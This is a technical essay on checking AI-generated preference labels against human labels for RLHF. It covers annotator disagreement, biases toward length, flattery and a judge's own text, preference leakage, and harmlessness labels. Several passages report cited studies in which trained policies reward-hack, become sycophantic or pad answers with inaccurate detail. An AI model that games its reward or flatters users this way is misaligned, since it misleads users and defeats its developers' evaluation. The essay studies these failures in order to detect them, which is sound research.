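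The researchers built a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then applied it to 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have more than one cause. The main ones were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
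| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The general pattern is convincing, but the exact shares are rough because the sample had only 50 pairs, so 14% is seven pairs. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed only moderately with each other about those causes (kappa just under 0.6).

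Disagreements about errors usually have a correct answer, which an annotator with more time, a reference solution or the right training could find. Adding votes from people who can't check the answer won't help. Even when two people notice the same mistake, they may differ on how much it matters.

When the task is unclear, which response is better depends on how the request is read. One HelpSteer2 user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other printed a database prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. A more precise guideline can settle which response is better, as it did for the dog pair.

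When annotators disagree over taste or values, a guideline that tells them to prefer shorter answers or softer refusals may bring them into agreement. That agreement reflects a decision the developer made on users' behalf. It doesn't show which response is better, and the guideline doesn't change what users prefer.

A developer can tell these cases apart by going back to the annotators. If they agree after seeing a worked solution, the item was hard but had an answer. If they agree after reading a more precise guideline, the original instructions were too vague. If they understand one another's reasons and still disagree, more labelling won't produce a single correct label.

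### How to sort the items

Sorting by several independent human labels is the most direct method, but with only a few labels per item, many items are misclassified. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, two annotators agree 52% of the time, so a developer with two labels per pair would classify more than half of such pairs as easy. Three annotators all agree on 28% of them, and five on about 9%. But adding annotators also makes it more likely that someone will dissent on an easy pair. If 95% of people prefer the same response, at least one of five annotators will dissent 23% of the time. It's therefore better to sort by the size of the majority than by whether anyone disagreed.

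The labels used to separate easy items from contested ones shouldn't also be used to measure agreement with the AI. On pairs where 60% of annotators would prefer one response and 40% the other, three annotators will sometimes all agree by chance. An AI labeller that always picks the more popular response will match those three on 77% of the pairs where they agree, but it would match a new annotator on only 60%. Leaving one annotator's labels out of the sorting and using them for the comparison avoids this inflation.

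Removing contested items can greatly increase measured agreement. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs from Anthropic's human-preference data, with two people per pair. When they removed the pairs on which the two differed by three or four points on a five-point preference scale, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. Removing the largest disagreements would raise kappa even if the labels were mostly noise, though Dsouza and Kovatchev take the increase as support for the quality of the remaining data.

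Dsouza and Kovatchev mainly asked whether the same items are always ambiguous. Each annotator judged the same material twice, once by rating single responses and once by comparing two responses. Serious disagreement affected 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons, but the two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. The researchers conclude that ambiguity depends more on task design than on the item.

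That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11, so the items do make some difference. With only two annotators, a truly contested item will also quite often show up as a disagreement in one format but not the other by chance. Still, the result is a good reason to sort items using labels in the same format as the training labels. Adding the ratings to the comparisons as extra votes raised agreement on the ambiguous pairs from strongly negative to slightly below zero, which still left them without a clear label.

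Asking annotators how confident they are costs less than hiring more of them, and Lee and colleagues used such ratings to pick their summarization pairs. However, a confidence rating reflects only one annotator's doubts, so it misses pairs on which annotators confidently disagree, like the 11% and 15% that Zhang and colleagues found.

An AI labeller's confidence has the same weakness, since Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed. The length of a model's reasoning may be more informative. In *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025), people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose between two posts when both contained the same slur, which is about 40% of the median decision time. Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, also wrote longer reasoning on those pairs,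 by over one standard deviation. This could help a developer find difficult items cheaply. But a long decision time doesn't always mean that people disagree, and they can also disagree about items they judge quickly.

Many synthetic datasets already contain a score for each response, so a developer can sort pairs by the margin between the two scores. In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs have a margin below one point. A small margin shows that the AI labeller scored the responses about equally, but the size of the margin doesn't show whether people would agree on which is better. If the labeller strongly favours long answers, a pair that divides people over length may get one of the widest margins in the set. Averaging scores for several qualities can also hide a conflict between them, such as when one response is much more honest and the other much more helpful.

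The last option is to run several AI labellers and treat their disagreements as a sign of a contested item. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with models of up to eight billion parameters, inferring each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the two responses. The overlap between the pairs that divided the models and the pairs that divided people was below 0.07. Asking the models directly how difficult an item was to judge worked no better. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may do better. A more lasting problem is that models often agree with one another more than people do, as they did in TaP, so this method will miss many of the items that divide people.

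Scores and model disagreement can still help a developer decide where to collect more human labels. The developer should also send annotators a random sample of the pairs that looked easy, because those will include contested pairs that the models missed.

### When an annotator would accept either label

A single careful annotator would often accept more than one label for an item, but the instructions force a choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and argue that it can make developers choose the wrong AI labeller. They compare forced choice, in which the rater picks one option, with a "response set", in which the rater selects every reasonable option.

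An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. A developer wants to remove comments that most people think could reasonably be called toxic. Of 100 comments, 30 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and 30 are borderline, meaning that every annotator considers both labels reasonable. When forced to choose, the annotators label the borderline comments "not toxic".

Two AI labellers get the clear comments right. For the borderline comments, Model X treats only "not toxic" as reasonable. Model Y, like the annotators, treats both labels as reasonable, but it answers "toxic" when it has to pick one.

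| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement under forced choice | 100% | 70% |
| Same removal decision as the annotators' response sets | 70% | 100% |

Forced choice favours Model X because that model happens to break ties the same way the annotators do. Model Y looks worse even though its interpretation of the comments matches theirs. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't expose the problem, since every annotator would answer the same way.

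In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the researchers propose measuring the distance between response sets:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert Y^{J} - Y^{H} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

For each item, $Y^{H}$ lists the share of people who would include each label in their response set, and $Y^{J}$ lists the share of the AI labeller's repeated answers that include it. On a borderline comment, every annotator would include both "toxic" and "not toxic", so $Y^{H}$ is (1, 1). $Y^{J}$ is also (1, 1) for Model Y, which gives a distance of 0, but it is (0, 1) for Model X, which gives a distance of 1. The average distance over all 100 comments, where lower is better, is 0.3 for Model X and 0 for Model Y.

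The toxicity experiment used Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, each rated by several people. Five commercial models rated the comments, and the researchers compared the model that ordinary agreement would select with the one their method selected. They first reported that the model selected by ordinary agreement performed 34% worse. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and gives the largest performance loss as 31%.

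The 31% figure comes from simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues used a parameter, $\beta$, for the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate $\beta$ for the AI labellers by asking in both formats, and on one task, rating the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. For the humans they had to assume a value, so they tried values across the models' range. The 31% is the worst case reported, and it shows how much the wrong choice can matter if people behave somewhat like the models.

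Reversals don't happen on every task. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, selecting by Cohen's kappa led to the same model as selecting by the downstream test. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated more accurately how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the study, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but came fourth under forced choice. Developers have since replaced these models, but newer ones must also break ties somehow, and a developer can't know which way they break them without asking in both formats.

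For preference pairs, the simplest precaution is to define the "tie" option. Without instructions, some annotators will use it only when two responses are equally good, while others will also use it when the choice depends on what the user wanted. A developer who has already collected forced choices can have additional items labelled in both formats. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 such items were enough to estimate how labels in one format correspond to labels in the other. However, this correspondence was the same for all their simulated annotators, and it may differ among real ones.

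### Whether to drop close pairs

A developer who has found the contested or close pairs has some reason to leave them out of training, because their labels are noisier. If labels favour the better response 95% of the time, ten pairs push the reward model in the right direction by a net of nine pairs, on average. At 60%, six pairs push the right way and four the wrong way, for a net of two. Where neither response is better, training on the label teaches the reward model one group's taste as though it were a fact.

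Zhang and colleagues observed this in reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one on HelpSteer2's ratings, with each item's annotations combined into a single label, and tested it on unseen pairs. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where they strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on the individual annotations instead did not solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at identifying which pairs would divide people.

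Training on pairs that are easy to label may add little that the policy still needs to learn. A reward model can separate a good answer from a garbled one without learning to choose between two competent refusals. The same is true of pairs built to differ clearly, as in RLCD, which prompts a model for one good and one bad response. Some developers accept this risk and train only on items with high agreement to get cleaner labels.

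In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback's preference pairs into three groups by the margin between their AI-assigned scores, then used DPO to train a separate Llama-3-8B model on 5,000 pairs from each group. The model trained on the widest margins had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, and win rates fell as the margins narrowed. Training on close pairs also reduced the loss more slowly.

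Part of the trouble may come from DPO rather than the labels. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The gap can widen even while both responses, including the one labeled better, become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Pang and colleagues report that it occurs often when the two responses are similar.

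Their alternative, MixDPO, keeps the close pairs. It first trains with DPO on the pairs with wider margins, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with a margin below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning makes the preferred response more probable and ignores the rejected one. They report that MixDPO consistently outperformed DPO and several of its variants across three benchmarks, with the largest gains on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for response length. They also cite earlier work in which dropping difficult pairs hurt DPO's performance on tests of truthfulness.

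These experiments are good evidence against discarding close pairs by default, but they don't show that the labels on those pairs were right. AI models supplied the scores that defined "close" and also judged the results, so people may not disagree about the pairs in the difficult group. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't use the comparison between the two responses. When the margin is under half a point, the rejected response is usually almost as good by the labeller's own scores, so training on it might have helped nearly as much.

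## Finding consistent errors that a high average conceals

Splitting agreement by difficulty shows where an AI labeller disagrees with people, but not whether its errors favour a particular kind of response. A reward model trained on many pairs partly averages out random errors. But if most errors favour the same thing, such as the longer response, the reward model learns to favour it too, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards it. This pattern, called systematic divergence, can produce the same average agreement as random errors.

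### Two labellers with 80% agreement

Suppose that people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. Labeller A gives the opposite of the human label on a random 20% of pairs, so it prefers the longer response on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of them. Labeller B also disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, but only by choosing the longer response where they chose the shorter one, so it prefers the longer response on 80%. Both labellers have 80% agreement. If the developer has shuffled the responses, both also have a kappa of 0.6, so correcting for chance doesn't separate them. Counting the disagreements in 1,000 pairs does:

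| | People preferred the longer response (600 pairs) | People preferred the shorter response (400 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A disagrees | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Labeller B disagrees | 0 | 200 (50%) |

Where people preferred the shorter response, Labeller B does no better than a coin.

To see what training does with these labels, imagine a reward model that can detect only which response is longer. Together the labels then act like one soft label, and the gap between the two scores settles at the log-odds of $p$, the share of labels that favour the longer response:

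$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reward gap for length is 0.41 points with the human labels, 0.24 with Labeller A's and 1.39 with Labeller B's. Labeller B's labels more than triple the reward for length, while Labeller A's random flips weaken it along with the reward for everything else. If people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, Labeller A does so 74% of the time, and the gap for correctness falls from 2.20 to 1.05, which is still much larger than the gap for length.

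The effect on the policy depends on how hard training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that strikes the best balance between a high reward and staying close to the starting model:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \propto \pi^{SFT}(y|x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the pressure, which rises as the price of moving away from the starting model falls. If the starting model writes the longer kind of response half the time, the three sets of labels lead to these shares of long responses:

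| Labels | Score gap | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.41 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| Labeller A | 0.24 | 56% | 67% | 92% |
| Labeller B | 1.39 | 80% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The penalty that Lee and colleagues used in their summarization experiments corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 19. A training run can stop long before the policy reaches this limit, and a real reward model also weighs many features besides length. But the table shows that optimization pressure can turn even people's own mild preference for length into a policy that hardly ever writes a short answer.

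Shapira and colleagues point out that the starting model matters too, because training has little to amplify if that model almost never shows the behaviour. With Labeller B's gap, a behaviour that begins at 1% rises only to 4% at $\lambda$ = 1, but it reaches 39% at $\lambda$ = 3, so a low starting rate protects less under stronger optimisation. In their sycophancy experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the policy's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

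### High agreement, different training behaviour

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that random errors aren't harmless either. They wanted a cheap substitute for crowdworkers so that researchers could test training methods before paying for human labels. They built 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003). The pool matched the majority label of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, while a held-out crowdworker matched that majority on 66% and a single GPT-4 prompt on 68%. For training, the researchers lowered the accuracy of the pool's labels by flipping 25% of them at random.

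The single GPT-4 prompt looked like the best substitute, but training on its labels gave different results from training on human labels. With human labels, the win rate rose as the policy earned higher scores from the reward model, then fell as the policy began reward hacking. Labels from the noisy pool reproduced this over-optimization, but with labels from the single prompt, the win rate never fell. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have concluded that generating 1,024 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one works much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning had the higher win rate, 55% to 51%.

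Dubois and colleagues traced most of the difference to random noise. When they left out the random label flips, over-optimization disappeared even with all 13 annotators. They also measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt.

A rate that low also means that the prompt's errors mostly repeat. For one of the best GPT-4 prompts, the majority of four labels still differed from the majority of four people on about 33% of pairs. A single label from a good prompt differs from the human majority about as often, so asking GPT-4 again removed almost none of the disagreement. Errors that repeat on the same pair don't necessarily favour the same feature across pairs, but querying the labeller more times on that pair can't average them out.

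Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with Davinci003 on 805 instructions:

| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool | 43% |

The GPT-4 prompt simulated human labelling poorly but produced better training labels than the pool. Noise can't fully explain this, because the human labels were almost as noisy as the pool's, yet they produced a policy with a win rate 12 points higher. One likely reason is that the human labels shared the human evaluators' leanings. The researchers also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times as high when training on human labels as when training on simulated ones, so the labels may not account for all of the gap.

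Dubois and colleagues checked two stylistic features, and the pool's preferences were close to people's on both. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the pool 64%. When only one response contained a list, people preferred that response 69% of the time and the pool 63%. Even so, 40 steps of reinforcement learning on human labels lengthened the average response from 278 characters to 683.

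### Agreement by type of prompt

An average can also mix tasks the labeller does well with tasks on which it is guessing. *HRLAIF* (2024), by Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare responses to about 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. The model received each pair in both orders and reasoned before scoring the responses. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs for each main type of prompt. The table gives the share of labels they agreed with, excluding ties, for this basic method and for the hybrid method the researchers developed afterwards.

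| Type of prompt | Basic labels | Hybrid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

A developer who tested the basic labels only on open questions would have seen 78% agreement and missed that the labels for multiple-choice questions were no better than chance. The researchers also noticed a pattern in the errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented responses, even on problems where correctness should have come first.

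They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the basic labels. In blind comparisons by human evaluators, the trained model's responses won against the starting model's 58.1% of the time. But when the evaluators judged each response on its own, the share they marked satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and of real help, fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, and later in training to 54.6%.

The researchers read the responses and found that the policy was winning mostly by adding detail and polish to answers that were already satisfactory. In other cases, the extra detail introduced mistakes. When one user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model supplied the line, while the new policy added a long stretch of the poem and an inaccurate commentary on it.

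The hybrid method separates correctness from style. For multiple-choice and mathematics prompts, the labeller first checks each response's final answer against a known solution and ranks every correct response above every wrong one. It compares the reasoning only among correct responses. Pairs of wrong responses count as ties, which add nothing to the reward model's loss. The researchers also used GPT-4 to find harmful responses from the starting model and paired about 1,000 of them with harmless rewrites.

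A policy trained on the hybrid labels won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model, slightly less than before, but its share of satisfactory responses rose to 65.0%. The test set had only 240 prompts, so compared with the starting model, the basic labels led to 11 fewer satisfactory responses and the hybrid labels to five more, a gain that could easily be luck. The 16-response gap between the two trained policies is better evidence, and benchmark results support it. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with the basic labels but did not change with the hybrid ones. Better labels didn't always improve the skill they covered, since all three models gave satisfactory answers to only 25% of the mathematics prompts.

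Like GPT-3.5-Turbo, the evaluators preferred more detailed and polished responses when they compared them. A developer who had asked them only which response was better would have recorded an improvement.

Breaking a result down by group can also mislead if a group has too little variation. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. Three AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported each decision. On 102 pairs, the rank correlation between a judge's scores and those of two human annotators was between 0.86 and 0.92. It was 0.78 to 0.87 among predicted non-matches, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among predicted matches.

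Much of the high overall figure probably came from the difference between the groups. The annotators gave matches 9.8 on average and non-matches 1.9, so a judge that merely scored matches high and non-matches low would have done well. But, as Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge, the weak correlation among matches doesn't prove that the judges assessed them poorly, because the annotators gave all 50 high scores, which left almost no ranking for a judge to reproduce. Reporting each group's average difference in scores alongside the correlation would help distinguish a poor judge from a group of items with nearly identical scores.

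### Pairs that differ in one feature

If an AI labeller prefers longer responses more often than people do, length may not be the cause, because longer responses also tend to contain more lists, claims and technical terms. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated these features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by constructing pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote a response to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both responses in the pair had been rewritten, so traces of rewriting couldn't be used to tell them apart.

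The researchers made 100 response pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then calculated each model's skew, which is how often it preferred the response with more of the feature, and its miscalibration, which is how often its choice differed from the human majority.

A large skew alone doesn't show an error. The models preferred the response with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15%, because people mostly preferred the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers have since replaced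 all three models, so the percentages are out of date, but the same pairs could be used to test a current labeller. A set of 100 pairs is enough to detect a skew as large as the one toward flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined possible sources of the reward models' leanings. In 2,500 examples from the models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response was labelled as the better one 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices on the constructed pairs (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). This fits the idea that reward models turn small imbalances in the labels into stronger preferences, although some of the leaning may have been present in the models before they were trained on any labels.

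The developer needs human labels for the constructed pairs, or a guideline that settles which response should win, because otherwise it's hard to tell whether a changed verdict is a mistake. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal kept the evidence fixed and reversed only the displayed decision, the judges' scores changed by more than two points on 53% to 99% of pairs under a detailed prompt. Some of that change was desirable, because a good judge should lower its score when a correct decision is replaced with a wrong one.

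### Favouring its own text and its relatives'

A labeller may also prefer text that it wrote. This bias can't favour either response when one model wrote both, as in *Constitutional AI*, but it can when the responses come from several models. For example, the pool that GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled for Li, Xiao and colleagues included responses from ChatGPT.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this bias by subtracting a "gold" judgment of a judge's responses from the score the judge gives them. If a judge gives its own responses 8.5 on average and the gold judgment is 7.5, the bias is one point. Counting how often a judge prefers its own responses doesn't measure the bias because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects, a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own response every time. The subtraction depends on accurate gold judgments, which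 may themselves be biased.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to test whether models' preference for their own answers was justified. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of this preference was justified because the answers were better. Models still sometimes preferred their own wrong answers, but long reasoning before the verdict made this less common. Self-preference therefore does the most damage on problems too hard for the labelling model, which human annotators may also be unable to check.

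The bias extends to models trained on the labeller's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. Their leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score is the mean of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

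For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't show that either judge is unbiased, because two judges that favour the same student would also produce it. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from an older series of the same family. The judges could not recognise their students' responses, but the style apparently influenced them. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic traits cut the score between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

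Training on labels passed on much less of this bias than training on text. The leakage score was 5.2% when the students learned by DPO from each large model's choices between two responses, instead of imitating its answers. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single pair of students, but it still gives developers a reason not to check a labeller's labels with a closely related model.

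### Looking for a direction in labels already collected

A developer who has human and AI labels for the same pairs can look for a lean without collecting anything new. Li, Sun and colleagues propose a measure called error bias, which compares the labeller's error rates in the two directions:

$$\text{error bias} = \frac{N(\text{AI: target, people: other})}{N(\text{people: other})} - \frac{N(\text{AI: other, people: target})}{N(\text{people: target})}$$

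$N$ counts pairs, and the "target" is whatever the developer suspects the labeller of favouring. In the length example, the target is the longer response, so Labeller A scores 20 − 20 = 0 points and Labeller B scores 50 − 0 = 50. The researchers applied the measure to pairs in which one response came from a model, such as Vicuna, trained on the output of GPT models. They found that GPT-4 favoured that response by 17.8 points, and adding an instruction to the prompt didn't reduce the bias.

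Noisy human labels can make an accurate labeller look biased on this measure. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, the AI labeller gets every pair right, and the annotators make random mistakes on 20%. More of their mistakes will favour the shorter response, because the longer one is better in more pairs. The AI labeller's error bias towards length will then be 13 points, though it has no bias towards length. Using the majority label of several annotators reduces this effect. Reading some of the pairs behind a suspicious figure also helps, since the labeller may have been right.

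Regression can test several features at once. The developer predicts the AI label from the human label and from the differences between the two responses:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{AI prefers 1})}{P(\text{AI prefers 2})} = \gamma h + \sum_k b_k\,(f_{k,1} - f_{k,2})$$

Here $h$ is 1 if people preferred the first response and −1 if they preferred the second, $\gamma$ measures how closely the AI follows human preferences, and $f_{k,1}$ and $f_{k,2}$ are the amounts of feature $k$ in the two responses. If $b_k$ is near zero, the feature adds little to the human label in predicting the AI's choice. If length is measured in hundreds of words and its coefficient is 0.5, an extra hundred words multiplies the AI's odds of choosing a response by about 1.65 among pairs with the same human label.

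The features can include which model wrote each response, the number of lists or headings, and whether the response agrees with the user. When two features nearly always occur together, regression can't separate their effects, and constructed pairs are the better test. Noisy human labels distort the coefficients just as they distort error bias. A developer who tests 20 features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm, so it's worth checking any lean on pairs that weren't used to find it.

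These calculations should be run separately for each topic and each source of responses, because opposite preferences can cancel out. If a labeller favours long answers to factual questions and short ones to requests for advice, its overall length coefficient may be close to zero. The sample size limits how finely the data can be divided. With 300 pairs and Labeller A's error rates, the margin of error on error bias is about nine points, and splitting the sample into ten topics would roughly triple it for each topic.

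### Errors that people share

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. If the annotators and the AI labeller make the same mistake, it counts as agreement, so a shared bias towards long or flattering responses raises the measured agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) assumes that a reward model can absorb annotators' biases and that training the policy can then amplify them.

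Sycophancy is the best-studied candidate, and how much human labellers favour it varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the responses in three human-labelled datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, almost the same as the preference for length in the example above. The figure was also 59% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, but only 52% for Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

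Agreeing with a user isn't a fault when the user is right, so the researchers also split the results by whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below are the share of cases in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
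| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. An AI labeller that flattered such users would often match those voters, and one that corrected them would lose agreement. Compared with the Community Alignment annotators, the flattering labeller would lose its advantage. (An AI model graded the responses for agreement and validity. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own on 92% of a sample, and two other graders found the same overall direction.)

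AI labellers can add sycophancy of their own through the criteria they apply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising a value rather than playing it down had raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The effect is modest considering that the researchers had picked the values to produce it, and values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions. But a constitution that asks for warmth or support could have this effect without mentioning agreement.

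Label agreement also can't reveal errors that the sampled comparisons don't test. If both responses in every pair accept the user's false premise, choosing between them can't penalise that mistake. The policy may also later write kinds of response that weren't in the sample.

More labels of the same sort won't expose these errors, and agreement among AI labellers can be especially misleading. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 13B to label tweets about Brexit for hate speech while playing six different annotators. At the most predictable setting, the six personas' labels had a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.81, compared with 0.35 for the real annotators. But the spread of labels differed from the human one, and models trained on the personas' labels did worse when tested on human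 labels.

To find a shared error, the developer needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on annotators' preferences. For mathematics, this can be a worked solution. For flattery, the developer can use pairs of responses to a claim known to be false, where one response politely corrects the user and the other agrees. The guideline determines the right label, so the developer can give the same pairs to the annotators and the AI labeller and see whether either mislabels them.

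## Checking harmlessness labels

Whether a response counts as harmless depends on what the developer has decided to allow. One developer may let its model explain to anyone how a common poison works, while another may want its model to ask why the user needs to know. When an AI labeller and a crowdworker disagree about such a response, either may have made a mistake, or they may have applied different rules, and the agreement rate is the same in each case.

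### Pairs with no difference in harm

Harmlessness is also hard to judge by comparing pairs of responses. A trained assistant usually gives two safe responses to the same prompt, and an untrained model may give two harmful ones. Annotators then have to choose based on something else, such as tone or helpfulness. When Lee and colleagues evaluated their finished policies, so many responses were equally safe that they had people mark each one as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them.

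*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both responses are harmful because they help a user who wants to make a false accusation against someone. The AI labeller still gave one a probability of 0.58 and the other 0.42, a stronger preference than it had on most pairs in that dataset.

Such pairs can hide how well a labeller recognises harm. Suppose that exactly one response is harmful in 20% of pairs, and that the two are equally safe or equally harmful in the rest:

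| Agreement with people | One harmful response (20%) | No difference in harm (80%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Labeller 2 | 60% | 75% | 72% |

Labeller 2 has the higher average, but it picks the harmful response in 40% of the pairs that contain exactly one. A developer can separate the two columns by having people mark each response as harmless or harmful before comparing the responses. Most of these marks will be "harmless", so the developer should report all four counts as well as any percentage.

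The labelling instructions can also cover more than harmlessness. Bai and colleagues gave their AI labeller 16 principles. Three call for a helpful response as well as a harmless one. Three, including one of those, discourage responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condemning. The labeller received one principle at random for each pair, so it could prefer a stern refusal under one principle and reject it under another. A developer who saves the principle with each label can calculate agreement for each principle separately.

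### What *Constitutional AI* compared

The main agreement test in *Constitutional AI* compared models' choices with the researchers' own rankings. Bai and colleagues had 221 comparisons from an earlier project, but newer models got well over 90% of them right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. On the combined set, large models that reasoned before answering approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match those reward models.

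This is evidence that the models could apply the researchers' standard, at least to the cases the researchers thought of. It doesn't show how often the labels on the 182,831 training pairs were right, because the test items weren't a sample of those pairs.

A smaller test used crowdworkers' ratings of 254 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke the assistant. The researchers included a conversation only if the crowdworker who held it and an independent reviewer had each given it the lowest or highest harmfulness score, which removed borderline cases. Even so, Yang and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that a model needed both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to do better than chance.

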